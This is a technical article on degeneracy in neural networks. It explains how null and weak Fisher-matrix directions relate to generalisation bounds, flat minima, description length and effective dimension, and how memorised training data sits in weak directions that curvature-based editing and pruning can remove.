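Large networks often predict new data well even though they have more parameters than training examples and could fit random labels. Degeneracy may explain this. If most parameter directions are null or weak, a network has fewer effective parameters than its size suggests. It could then represent fewer functions and would be less able to fit noise, so the generalisation gap (the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data) should be small.

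Whether a low Fisher rank means that the network can represent only a small range of functions depends on the inputs over which the matrix is averaged. In a ReLU network with the shape of the 55,050-parameter digit recogniser, only 193 null directions typically come from the architecture, so removing them barely reduces the parameter count. Averaging over only 1,000 training images adds tens of thousands more, but most of these can change the predictions on other images.

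### Redundancy on every input and redundancy on the training data

Two polynomial models with five parameters each show the difference:

$$f(x)=a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2+a_3x^3+a_4x^4,\qquad g(x)=(a+b)+(c+d)\,x+e\,x^2.$$

Suppose the training inputs are $-1$, 0 and 1, with targets 1, 0 and 1. On these inputs both Fisher matrices have rank 3, so each model has two null directions. In $g$, the null directions trade $a$ against $b$ and $c$ against $d$, which never changes the function. The only perfect fit $g$ can represent is $x^2$, as it would be for a quadratic with three coefficients.

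Moving along the null directions of $f$ adds multiples of $x^3-x$ and $x^4-x^2$ to the function. These polynomials are zero at all three training inputs but equal 6 and 12 at $x=2$, so $f$ can make any prediction there without changing its fit to the data. On a broad distribution of inputs, the Fisher matrix of $f$ has rank 5, while that of $g$ still has rank 3.

In the terms used earlier, the redundancy in $g$ is intrinsic and the extra redundancy in $f$ is extrinsic. Sun and Nielsen (2021), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, call them intrinsic and observed singularity. (Their "neuromanifold" is the parameter space.) Intrinsic singularity makes the class of functions smaller than the parameter count suggests. Observed singularity means only that the data do not determine which function in the class to choose, and it does not make the class any smaller.

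The training method then determines which solution is reached. Gradient descent on $f$ with every coefficient starting at zero converges to $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12x^4$, which predicts 10 at $x=2$. If $a_4$ starts at 10 instead, it converges to $-4.5x^2+5.5x^4$, which predicts 70. Both solutions fit the data perfectly and have the same null directions, so limited data make overfitting possible but not inevitable.

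At particular parameter settings, extra directions can also be null on every input. The model $a+bx+cd\,x^2$ has rank 3 at most settings but rank 2 at $c=d=0$, where it computes a straight line and changing $c$ or $d$ alone keeps it straight. The lower rank accompanies a simpler function here, but the same line has rank 3 at $c=0$ and $d=5$, because a small change in $c$ bends it. A simple function therefore need not have a low rank, and a preference for the low-rank version has to come from the learning method. In Bayesian learning, it can come from Watanabe's learning coefficient.

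### How much noise can a degenerate network fit?

Classical learning theory measures the flexibility of a family of functions by its pseudodimension. This is the largest number of inputs that can be assigned thresholds, one each, so that the family contains a function for every combination of outputs above and below the thresholds. If the pseudodimension is small compared with the number of training examples, the theory bounds the generalisation gap. The pseudodimension is 5 for the quartic $f$ and 3 for $g$, so redundancy on every input does reduce it.

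Grigsby and Lindsey define a local version for ReLU networks, the persistent pseudodimension. It is the largest number of inputs at which arbitrarily small parameter changes can raise and lower the outputs in every combination. They prove that, for networks with one output, it is at least the functional dimension at almost every parameter vector. This is because if the Jacobian on $r$ inputs has rank $r$, a small parameter step can change the $r$ outputs in any direction, and so can raise and lower them in all $2^r$ combinations.

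The explanation of generalisation works only if the opposite inequality holds, so that a low functional dimension guarantees little flexibility. Grigsby and Lindsey prove an upper bound by treating the Jacobian's entries as polynomials in the parameters and counting the rows that are linearly independent when the coefficients must be constants. They conjecture that the upper and lower bounds are equal for almost every parameter vector. The exceptions matter at singular points. For example, the Jacobian of the model $y=\theta^3x$ has rank 0 at $\theta=0$, but small changes in $\theta$ can still raise or lower the output.

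Proving the conjecture would still leave a gap in the argument, because the persistent pseudodimension describes the functions near one parameter vector, and training selects that vector from the whole parameter space after seeing the data. Grigsby and Lindsey name generalisation bounds that vary across parameter space as a goal for future work.

The number of null directions on the training data also does not limit how much noise a network can fit. Consider a network with a million parameters and 1,000 training outputs. If its Jacobian has rank 1,000, it has 999,000 null directions, yet a small parameter step can still produce any small change in the 1,000 outputs. Doubling the number of parameters would add another million null directions, and all of these changes would remain possible. Some become impossible only if the rank falls below the number of outputs.

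Weak directions are a more plausible obstacle to fitting noise. In regression, suppose a pattern of output changes is an eigenvector of the tangent kernel with eigenvalue $\mu$. To first order, producing that pattern with root-mean-square size $\delta$ takes a parameter step of length at least $\delta/\sqrt\mu$. With $\delta=0.1$, the step is 0.1 if $\mu=1$ and 10 if $\mu=0.0001$. Gradient descent also needs time proportional to $1/\mu$ to fit the pattern. Training that stops early or keeps the weights near their starting values therefore leaves much of the noise in weak directions unfitted. This helps generalisation only if the signal in the labels lies mainly along stiff directions.

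### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

In an older form of the argument, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima, around which the loss stays nearly constant over a large region, lead to good generalisation. The weights at a flat minimum need little precision, so they take few bits to describe, and a short description suggests little overfitting.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that the usual measures of flatness change when one rescales a ReLU unit, although the function and its test error stay the same. A single unit with a bias is enough to show this. Let

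$$f(x)=a\,\sigma(wx+b),\qquad w=b=a=1,$$

and let the training inputs be 0 and 2, with targets 1 and 3, which the unit fits exactly. Half the mean squared error then has a Hessian equal to the Fisher matrix. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by 0.1 and $a$ by 10 gives the same function, but the matrix changes from

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&3\\1&1&2\\3&2&5\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}200&100&3\\100&100&2\\3&2&0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

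| Quantity | $(w,b,a)=(1,1,1)$ | $(w,b,a)=(0.1,0.1,10)$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rank | 2 | 2 |
| $\theta^\top F\theta$ | 20 | 20 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 7.61 | 261.9 |
| Other non-zero eigenvalue | 0.39 | 38.2 |
| Trace | 8 | 300.05 |
| Largest rise in loss within distance 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.3 |

Rescaling the parameters from $\theta$ to $D\theta$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix, turns $F$ into $D^{-1}FD^{-1}$. This preserves the rank but generally changes the eigenvalues and the trace. It also leaves $\theta^\top F\theta$ unchanged, because the factors of $D$ cancel.

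Dinh and colleagues prove that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum with a non-zero Hessian. The volume of the surrounding low-loss region can't distinguish flat minima from sharp ones either, because it is infinite at every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero. Rescaling moves a small box of parameters with nearly the same loss elsewhere and multiplies its volume by a power of the scale factor. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling can make the box arbitrarily large. If they have equal numbers, the box's volume stays the same, but repeated rescaling produces infinitely many separate boxes in the same connected region, so their total volume is infinite.

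The objection shows that flatness in ordinary parameter coordinates cannot by itself cause good generalisation, but the two may still be correlated among the networks that training finds. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) accepts the counterexamples but reports a strong correlation between sharpness and test error in practice. It cites a 2019 comparison of more than 40 complexity measures in which sharpness measures were the best predictors of generalisation.

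Gradient flow gives one reason why the correlation can survive. The gradient is perpendicular to the null direction $(w,b,-a)$, so $w^2+b^2-a^2$ stays constant during training if the steps are very small. This quantity is 1 at the first setting in the table and $-99.98$ at the second, so runs that start with similar small weights never reach two such different versions of the same function.

One can also change the measure of flatness. *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima* (2019) treats all rescaled copies of a network as one point and defines a Hessian-based measure on the quotient space. By this measure, training with large batches still led to sharper minima than training with small ones, so the difference in sharpness is not just an effect of scaling.

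### A description length for singular models

The minimum description length principle makes the link between flatness and short descriptions precise. It prefers the model that gives the shortest code for the data, including the cost of describing the parameters. For $n$ examples and best-fitting parameters $\hat\theta$, the classical approximation to this length is

$$-\log p(\text{data}\mid\hat\theta)+\frac P2\log\frac n{2\pi}+\log\!\int\!\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}\,d\theta+\frac12\log\frac{\det F_n(\hat\theta)}{\det F(\hat\theta)},$$

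where $F_n$ averages over the training inputs only. The first term measures the fit, and the second charges about $\tfrac12\log n$ for each parameter, as BIC does. The integral is the volume of the model in the Fisher metric, and the last term compares the curvature on the training data with the expected curvature.

The formula is undefined if $F$ is singular. In the product model $y=abx$, the determinant is zero everywhere, so the third term is the logarithm of zero and the fourth contains zero divided by zero. Sun and Nielsen point out that the integral may also be infinite in other networks.

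They replace the prior behind the classical formula by a Gaussian density with standard deviation $s$, multiplied by $\sqrt{\det(F+\varepsilon I)}$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$. The added $\varepsilon I$ keeps the determinant positive, and the Gaussian keeps the total volume under control. The derivation expands the log-likelihood to second order, assumes that the Fisher matrix hardly varies near the best fit, and drops a term that depends on the size of the weights. If the matrix is also constant and diagonal wherever the prior has most of its weight, the length simplifies to

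$$-\log p(\text{data}\mid\hat\theta)+\frac P2\log n+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^P\log\Big(\mu_i+\frac1{ns^2}\Big).$$

The simplified version also omits the constant $P\log s$. With the constant restored, a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$ adds $\tfrac12\log(1+ns^2\mu)$ to the code length. With 1,000 examples and $s=1$, this is 3.45 for $\mu=1$, 0.35 for $\mu=0.001$ and zero for a null direction. A network with many weak and null directions can therefore have a much shorter code than BIC implies.

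Sun and Nielsen go further and argue that the complexity becomes negative as a network grows. Their argument expands the logarithm to second order around the mean eigenvalue, which is unreliable in a wide network because a few eigenvalues are far above the mean and most are far below it. The logarithm is smallest at $\mu=0$, where the last sum exactly offsets the penalty for the parameter once the constant is restored. Within the simplified formula, null directions can therefore stop extra parameters from increasing the complexity, but they cannot make those parameters reduce it.

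The code length also depends on the coordinates, because the Gaussian prior depends on the size of the weights. With $n=1{,}000$ and $s=1$, the penalty for the ReLU unit rises from 7.5 to 11.5 after the rescaling. If the eigenvalues are computed from the training data, a direction that is null only on those data also adds no penalty, as with the two extra directions of the quartic. Sun and Nielsen acknowledge that the relationship between description length and generalisation is unclear. Their only numerical illustration is a simulated comparison with BIC that uses hand-picked constants.

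### The Fisher-Rao norm

*Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* avoids the rescaling problem by measuring complexity with $\theta^\top F\theta$, the square of what it calls the Fisher-Rao norm. This is the squared Fisher length of the parameter vector, so one can think of it as a rough squared distance from the origin.

For ReLU networks without biases, the norm has a simple formula. If the network has $L$ layers of weights, multiplying every weight by $r$ multiplies the output by $r^L$. Differentiating at $r=1$ gives $J\theta=Lf_\theta$, and so

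$$\theta^\top F\theta=L^2\,\mathbb E_x\big[f_\theta(x)^\top G\,f_\theta(x)\big].$$

Any two parameter vectors of the same architecture that compute the same function therefore have the same norm, whether or not a rescaling connects them. But the norm is not invariant under every change of parameters. In the product model it is $4a^2b^2$, but if $c=ab$ is the only parameter it is $c^2$, a quarter as large for the same function.

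For regression with noise of variance 1, $\theta^\top F\theta$ is $L^2$ times the mean squared output. All networks of the same depth that fit the training targets perfectly therefore have the same norm on the training inputs, whether or not they generalise, and their norms can differ only on other inputs.

For classification, $\theta^\top F\theta$ is $L^2$ times the average variance of the logits under the predicted probabilities. For a two-class network with logits 2 and 0, this variance is 0.42. Multiplying the last layer by 5 leaves every decision unchanged but reduces the variance to 0.0045. A network can therefore lower $\theta^\top F\theta$ by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

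The strongest theorem about the norm is for deep linear networks with one output. It bounds the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random plus and minus signs on the data. If the input correlation matrix has full rank, the class of networks with a norm of at most $L\gamma$ has an expected complexity of at most $\gamma\sqrt{p/n}$, where $p$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is the number of examples. With 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, the bound is about $0.11\gamma$, whatever the network's width or depth. But a deep linear network computes only linear functions, so this is in effect a bound for linear models with $p$ coefficients.

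For ReLU networks, the bound contains an extra approximation error. This error is the largest distance from a function with a small Fisher-Rao norm to the nearest function in a smaller class, for which earlier work had proved a bound. The paper does not show that this error is small, and more data do not reduce it.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and networks with two hidden layers of 200 to 1,000 units, and replaced varying shares of the labels with random ones. The version of the norm that uses labels from the data fell as the width grew, together with the generalisation gap. Labels had a similar effect on the norm and on an older measure, the spectral norm, which is the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices:

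| Measure | True labels | Random labels | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fisher-Rao norm, labels from the model | 1.61 | 2.12 | 0.76 |
| Fisher-Rao norm, labels from the data | 22.68 | 35.98 | 0.63 |
| Spectral norm | 136.67 | 205.56 | 0.66 |

The version with labels from the data separates the two cases slightly better than the spectral norm does, while the version that uses the actual Fisher matrix separates them less well. The quantity that correlates most strongly with the gap therefore also depends on how well the network predicts the labels in the data.

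### Effective dimension and the right kind of simplicity

Abbas and colleagues proposed an effective dimension that counts directions on a logarithmic scale. Let $\bar F$ be the Fisher matrix multiplied by a constant so that its average trace over a parameter region of volume $V$ equals $P$. The effective dimension for $n$ examples is

$$d_n=\frac{2\log\Big(\frac1V\int\sqrt{\det(I+c_n\bar F(\theta))}\,d\theta\Big)}{\log c_n},\qquad c_n=\frac{n}{2\pi\log n}.$$

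The identity matrix keeps the determinant positive when $\bar F$ is singular. If $\bar F$ is the same everywhere and has eigenvalues $\bar\mu_i$, the formula becomes $\sum_i\log(1+c_n\bar\mu_i)/\log c_n$. Each null direction contributes 0, and each other direction contributes an amount that approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

The global version describes an architecture before training. Training restricts which parameters a model reaches, so *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) introduces a local version that averages only near the trained parameters, and uses it to bound the generalisation error. Multiplying the whole Fisher matrix by a constant doesn't change this measure, but rescaling one unit does. With 1,000 examples and a very small neighbourhood, rescaling raises the effective dimension of the ReLU unit from 1.81 to 2.04 without changing the function or the rank.

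Pastori, Eyring and Schwabe (2025) showed in *Fisher Information, Training and Bias in Fourier Regression Models* that a low effective dimension is useful only if the functions the model can still readily produce suit the task. Their models are sums of sines and cosines whose coefficients depend on the parameters, a form that also describes many quantum neural networks. In each model, a list of strengths determines how much the parameters can move the output along different combinations of sines and cosines. If the strengths fall off quickly, the Fisher matrix has a few dominant eigenvalues and the effective dimension is low.

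Pastori and colleagues compared models with high and low effective dimensions on targets that the models could represent exactly and on targets unrelated to the models. In one experiment, they trained models with seven parameters and 17 basis functions on 25 examples, starting from 30 random initialisations. The models with the lower effective dimension reached a lower error on the representable targets, while those with the higher effective dimension usually did better on the unrelated ones. The same pattern appeared in larger models with four inputs and 24 parameters.

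When there were more parameters than basis functions, a low effective dimension still helped on representable targets, but by less. Pastori and colleagues suggest that redundant parameters make the best fit easier to find even when the effective dimension is high. The experiments measured only training error, so they concern how easily a model learns a target, and Pastori and colleagues leave generalisation to future work. Even so, the reversal between the two kinds of target is evidence against choosing an architecture by effective dimension alone.

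### Fisher width and the softmax experiments

Vu (2026), in *Fisher Width*, measures a whole set $T$ of parameter changes instead of one trained network. The width is

$$w_F(T)=\mathbb E_g\Big[\sup_{v\in T}\,g^\top F^{1/2}v\Big],$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. One stretches the set by $F^{1/2}$, measures how far it extends in a random direction and averages over directions. For a ball of radius $r$, the width lies between $0.80\,r\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}F}$ and $r\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}F}$, so null directions add nothing. For the ReLU unit and a ball of radius 1, the upper limit rises from 2.8 to 17.3 after the rescaling. The width stays the same if one transforms the ball together with the parameters, but the ball then becomes an ellipsoid. The result therefore depends on which set one chooses to measure.

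Vu proves a generalisation bound under two conditions. The loss must lie between 0 and a constant $B$, and on every possible example it must change by at most $K$ times the Fisher length of a parameter change, measured at a fixed base point. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the generalisation gap for every parameter vector in $T$ is then at most

$$\frac{C\,K\,w_F(T-T)}{\sqrt n}+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

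where $C$ is a universal constant and $T-T$ is the set of differences between members of $T$. (The theorem also subtracts a reference loss, so that only differences within $T$ count.)

Vu's condition on the loss requires that a parameter change with zero Fisher length leave the loss unchanged on every example, including new ones. Exact symmetries meet this requirement, but the quartic's extra null directions do not when the Fisher matrix is computed from the three training inputs, because they change the prediction at $x=2$. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the Fisher matrix has full rank.

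Weak directions reduce the width but can also increase the estimate of $K$, so they need not tighten the bound. For softmax regression with inputs no longer than $R$, Vu shows that $K=\sqrt2\,R/\sqrt{\mu_{\min}}$ is large enough, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest Fisher eigenvalue after removing equal shifts of all logits. With $R=1$ and $\mu_{\min}=0.0001$, this gives $K=141$. Vu lists verifying the condition for neural networks as an open problem.

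The Fisher width is the right scale for the gap in at least one setting. For exponential families with the negative log-likelihood as the loss and data drawn from the model at the base point, the expected largest gap over a small ball, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, converges to the Fisher width. Across examples, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood at the base point has covariance equal to the Fisher matrix. The gradient of another loss need not have this covariance, so the lower bound does not carry over to general losses.

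Vu measured the gap for softmax regression on the MNIST digits, a model with 7,840 parameters and no hidden layer. The experiment used seven training sets of 200 to 20,000 images, four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and ten random seeds. For each penalty strength, a straight line in $1/\sqrt n$ explained between 93.5 and 98.7 per cent of the variance in the gap. All 28 average gaps were below 2.672 times the width divided by $\sqrt n$.

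This agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of the width, because Vu chose the factor 2.672 to fit the data and many complexity bounds predict the same dependence on $n$. In a separate experiment on telling zeros from ones, the width rose from 0.028 without a penalty to 8.25 with the strongest one. Such a penalty normally reduces overfitting, so a measure of complexity should fall. The width rises because the penalty makes the predictions less confident, which enlarges the Fisher matrix.

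A stricter test would compare networks that fit the same training set equally well but differ in test error. Neither the number of examples nor the training loss could then produce the correlation, and a useful measure would have to give higher values to the networks that overfit.

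## What networks store in weak directions, and what can be removed

Moving a network's parameters along a weak direction changes its predictions little on average, but can change them a lot for a few inputs. Trained networks appear to store some of their memorised training examples in such directions. Removing these directions stopped a language model from reciting most of the passages it had memorised. The model still did well on tests of logic, but became worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. Weak directions also suggest that networks could be much smaller, although deleting individual weights removes only part of this redundancy.

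### Why memorised examples should lie in weak directions

The Fisher matrix is an average of one matrix per input, $F=\frac1N\sum_iF_i$, where $F_i$ measures how much a parameter step changes the prediction on input $i$. If many inputs rely on the same feature, their matrices assign length to the same directions, and averaging preserves that length. A feature that only one example relies on contributes length through a single term, which becomes small when divided by $N$.

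Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and each $F_i$ has eigenvalue 1 in a direction that all the examples share and eigenvalue 100 in a private direction, perpendicular to the shared direction and to every other private direction. In the average of the $F_i$, the shared direction has eigenvalue 1 and each private direction has eigenvalue $100/1{,}000=0.1$.

Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, describes the same reversal in its explainer *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*. Earlier studies found high curvature at individual memorised examples, because a small change to the weights breaks exact recall. Over a whole data set, the loss is nearly flat in the same directions.

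The Fisher matrix is an average over inputs, so a direction that stores a general rule needed for only one input in 1,000 can have as small an eigenvalue as one that stores a memorised sentence. A small eigenvalue therefore shows that few inputs depend strongly on a direction, but does not show whether the direction stores memorised content.

### Removing weak directions from a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested the idea on OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its training text is public, so they could search it for passages that the model recites. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly.

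They estimated the Fisher matrix with K-FAC from about 20 million tokens. If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of a layer's activation matrix $A$ with eigenvalue $\alpha_j$, and $u_i$ is an eigenvector of its gradient matrix $G$ with eigenvalue $\gamma_i$, then $u_iv_j^\top$ is a direction in the space of weight matrices with estimated curvature $\gamma_i\alpha_j$. Every weight matrix is a sum of such directions:

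$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j.$$

The edit ranks the pairs by $\gamma_i\alpha_j$, keeps the highest-ranked pairs that together account for 60 per cent of the total curvature, and sets the other $C_{ij}$ to zero. Merullo and colleagues applied it to two weight matrices in each of three late layers. The calculation doesn't require a list of memorised passages, but they used some memorised passages to choose the layers.

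The table compares the curvature edit with two other methods. One keeps only the largest singular values of chosen weight matrices. The other, BalancedSubnet, learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model forgets a given list of passages. Neither the curvature edit nor BalancedSubnet used the quotations for training or tuning. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text, so lower is better.

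| Model | Training passages recited (%) | Historical quotations recited (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |

The curvature edit generalised to the quotations much better than BalancedSubnet. But the singular-value method did almost as well without any curvature estimate, so these scores alone don't show that curvature is the right way to sort the weights. Merullo and colleagues suggest that large singular values may line up with stiff directions, but they did not test this directly. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a model with 1 billion parameters, where 27.7 per cent of the quotations remained after it, compared with 39.6 per cent after the singular-value method.

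The curvature edit also did better than the singular-value method on an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. Both methods reduced the share of these images given their memorised label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. After the curvature edit, the classifier gave the true label to 66.5 per cent of them, compared with 58.9 per cent after the singular-value method and 10.5 per cent before editing. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent, still below the 77.2 per cent of a classifier trained without random labels.

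### Reasoning, arithmetic and facts

On the main benchmarks, the edited language model kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original score in logical reasoning and 93 to 99 per cent in answering questions about a supplied text. It kept 74 to 86 per cent when it had to recall the facts itself, and 66 to 74 per cent in mathematics. Some individual scores were:

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
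| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Trivia with an article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |

Many of the edited model's new mistakes in mathematics seem to be calculation errors. In one problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as the original model but ended with $20+80+160=220$. It recalled common facts better than rare ones. Its accuracy hardly changed for naming a country's largest city but fell by 78 per cent for naming a company's chief executive.

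Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised the sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other inputs use. Averaging over inputs would make the directions weak in both cases, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Merullo and colleagues also don't claim that the edit erases memories completely, since memorised text often returns after further training.

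### Exact Fisher matrices on CIFAR-10

K-FAC may rank the weakest directions wrongly. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues avoided this problem in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) by computing the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They trained it on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 500 randomly labelled images of random noise. No general rule predicts these random labels, so the network had to memorise them, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training images. They then projected one layer's weights onto that layer's $k$ stiffest eigenvectors.

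In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for near-maximum accuracy on both old and new photographs. This layer has 432 weights in the standard design, so the projection kept about a tenth of its dimensions. Accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30 per cent, but guessing would give 10 per cent, so the network probably retained some of the memorised labels.

In the last layer, accuracy on photographs rose with accuracy on noise images as $k$ increased, so no choice of $k$ separated the two. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that by this layer the network represents both kinds of image in the same way. Projection can therefore remove memorised content only from certain layers.

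They also measured how many images contribute to each eigenvalue. If $c_i=u^\top F_iu$ is the contribution of image $i$ to the eigenvalue of eigenvector $u$, the participation ratio is $(\sum_ic_i)^2/(n\sum_ic_i^2)$. It equals 1 if all $n$ images contribute equally, and 0.01 if ten images out of 1,000 contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing. In the first layer, the ratio fell roughly tenfold from the stiffest eigenvectors to the weakest. Photographs contributed most to the largest eigenvalues and noise images to the smallest, as expected from the averaging argument.

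However, the noise images must share some directions that matter little for photographs. Removing the top nine eigenvectors of a single noise image's Fisher matrix reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100 to 75.6 per cent, but accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3 to 83.4 per cent.

### Wrong labels and the choice of data

In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave a tenth of the photographs wrong labels. As before, projecting the first layer affected the memorised labels more than the correct ones, and the network then often assigned the mislabelled photographs to their true class. But in this layer, mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed to the eigenvalues in the same ratio across the whole spectrum, so dilution of rare features can't fully explain the result.

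The outcome also depended on which photographs went into the Fisher matrix. In a late convolutional layer, projection separated the two groups well when the matrix averaged only over correctly labelled photographs, but much less well when it included the mislabelled ones. Projecting all the layers together separated the groups only when the mislabelled photographs were left out. Removing wrong labels from a whole network this way would therefore first require a set of photographs known to have correct labels.

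In a third experiment, on memorised tasks, a small transformer received pairs $(x,y)$ with $y=w\cdot x$ and had to infer the hidden vector $w$ to predict the last $y$. It trained on a limited set of vectors. Its performance on new vectors improved at first, then got worse as it memorised the training set. Projecting the feed-forward weights of its second block onto stiff directions recovered about half of the performance it had lost on new vectors, but made it worse on the memorised ones. The same projection in any other part of the network made it worse on both.

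### When removing weak directions helps

Bernstein and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear model. Each of $n$ examples has $r$ informative features and $d$ "barcode" features, which are independent Gaussians of variance 1. The barcodes carry no information about the labels but do distinguish the examples, so least squares can use them to fit labels with randomly flipped signs. Deleting the fitted barcode coefficients reduces the expected squared error on new examples by

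$$s^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

where $s^2$ is the total variance of the label noise. With $n=1{,}000$ and $r=10$, the reduction is $0.10\,s^2$ for 89 barcode features and $3.9\,s^2$ for 789.

This calculation assumes we know which features are barcodes. If we have to find them from the eigenvectors of the data, an informative feature stands out only if its variance exceeds $1+\sqrt{d/(n-r)}$, which is 1.30 in the first case and 1.89 in the second. Weaker informative features mix with the barcodes, so removing weak directions discards useful information as well as noise. To minimize error, it is then best to remove nothing when few labels are wrong and some of the weak directions when more are wrong.

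### Pruning by curvature

Researchers used curvature to shrink networks long before they used it to study memorisation. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated how much the loss would rise if they set a weight $\theta_k$ to zero. At a minimum of the loss, and ignoring interactions between weights, the rise is about

$$\tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,\theta_k^2,$$

where $h_{kk}$ is the diagonal entry of the Hessian. They called this the weight's saliency and deleted the weights with the lowest values.

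Their digit recogniser had 2,578 free parameters. The saliencies predicted the loss well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30 per cent of the total. Beyond that, the loss rose faster than predicted, because interactions and higher-order terms became important. With retraining, they could delete about 60 per cent of the parameters and keep almost the same performance.

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used the whole Hessian, which makes it possible to adjust the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. This works well for one weight at a time, but it can fail when many go at once. Wang, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *EigenDamage*, illustrate the problem with three weights, all equal to 1, and the Hessian

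$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.99&0.01\\0.99&1&0.01\\0.01&0.01&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

By saliency, deleting the third weight raises the loss least, by 0.25. With compensation, deleting the first weight raises it by only 0.01, because the second can be adjusted to make up for it. The same is true of deleting the second weight and adjusting the first. But deleting both raises the loss by 1.99, not by the 0.02 predicted from adding the two increases. Choosing weights by saliency avoids this mistake, since the third weight and one of the others are deleted, which raises the loss by 0.76.

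Wang and colleagues express each layer's weights in the basis of its K-FAC eigenvectors and delete components in that basis, because these components interact less than individual weights do. Repeated rounds of this method made a wide residual network ten times smaller with negligible loss of accuracy. Merullo and colleagues edit weights in the same basis but rank components by curvature alone, while Wang and colleagues also consider each component's size.

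More recent work applies curvature to language models. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) compresses them layer by layer using a loss based on K-FAC, and *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) also estimates the curvature between layers for models with billions of parameters.

### How many directions does a network need?

Matveev and colleagues measure redundancy without deleting any weights. They start from the Hessian of their behavioural loss, which equals the Fisher matrix for outputs with Gaussian noise of variance 1. They take the difference between the trained parameters and a reference point, either zero or the initial parameters, and keep only its components along the $k$ stiffest eigenvectors. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest $k$ at which the resulting network reaches a chosen level of performance.

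Matveev and colleagues varied the network's size while keeping the task fixed by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network with ten inputs, ten hidden ReLUs and ten outputs. The students had between 3 and 20 hidden units, and each extra unit added 21 parameters. The recovery rank grew by 10.8 directions per added unit up to the teacher's width, but by only 1.7 beyond it. They estimated from the data that this change occurred at 9.5 units, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 8.6 to 11.3.

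This result holds for moderate tolerances. When the projected network had to match the trained one very closely, the rank kept growing with width, because many directions with small non-zero eigenvalues began to matter. The extra parameters were therefore nearly, but not exactly, redundant.

In classifiers for the MNIST digits, by contrast, the recovery rank grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters across five networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 160 units. Matveev and colleagues interpret this to mean that extra width still adds relevant directions, as in the narrow students. Yet accuracy on new digits was 96.7 per cent at width 64 and 96.9 per cent at width 160, so the added directions did little for performance.

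The MNIST experiment also had only one training run per width, and it measured the change from the initial parameters. The curve in the teacher-student experiment flattened less too when the change was measured this way. It is therefore unclear whether larger networks become proportionally more redundant on real tasks.

### Why pruning misses some of the redundancy

Matveev and colleagues compared the recovery rank with the number of parameters that three pruning rules had to keep when the network was not retrained. The rules removed the smallest weights, the weights with the lowest saliency, or whole hidden units. In students wider than the teacher, this number kept growing with width under all three rules, although the recovery rank had almost levelled off.

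Part of the difference arose because nothing compensated for the deleted weights. When the output layer was refitted after each removal, the count for whole units levelled off as well, but the counts for the other two rules still increased notably.

The rest may arise because the redundant directions combine many weights. The product model $y=abx$ is an extreme case, because setting either parameter to zero makes the output zero for every input, which changes the function unless $ab$ is already zero.

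Eigenvectors can combine weights, but they take a lot of space because each has as many entries as the network has parameters. Storing 1,000 of them for the 55,050-parameter digit recogniser would take about 55 million numbers. Compression would need a set of directions that suits the function and can be described with few numbers, such as the Kronecker products of K-FAC.

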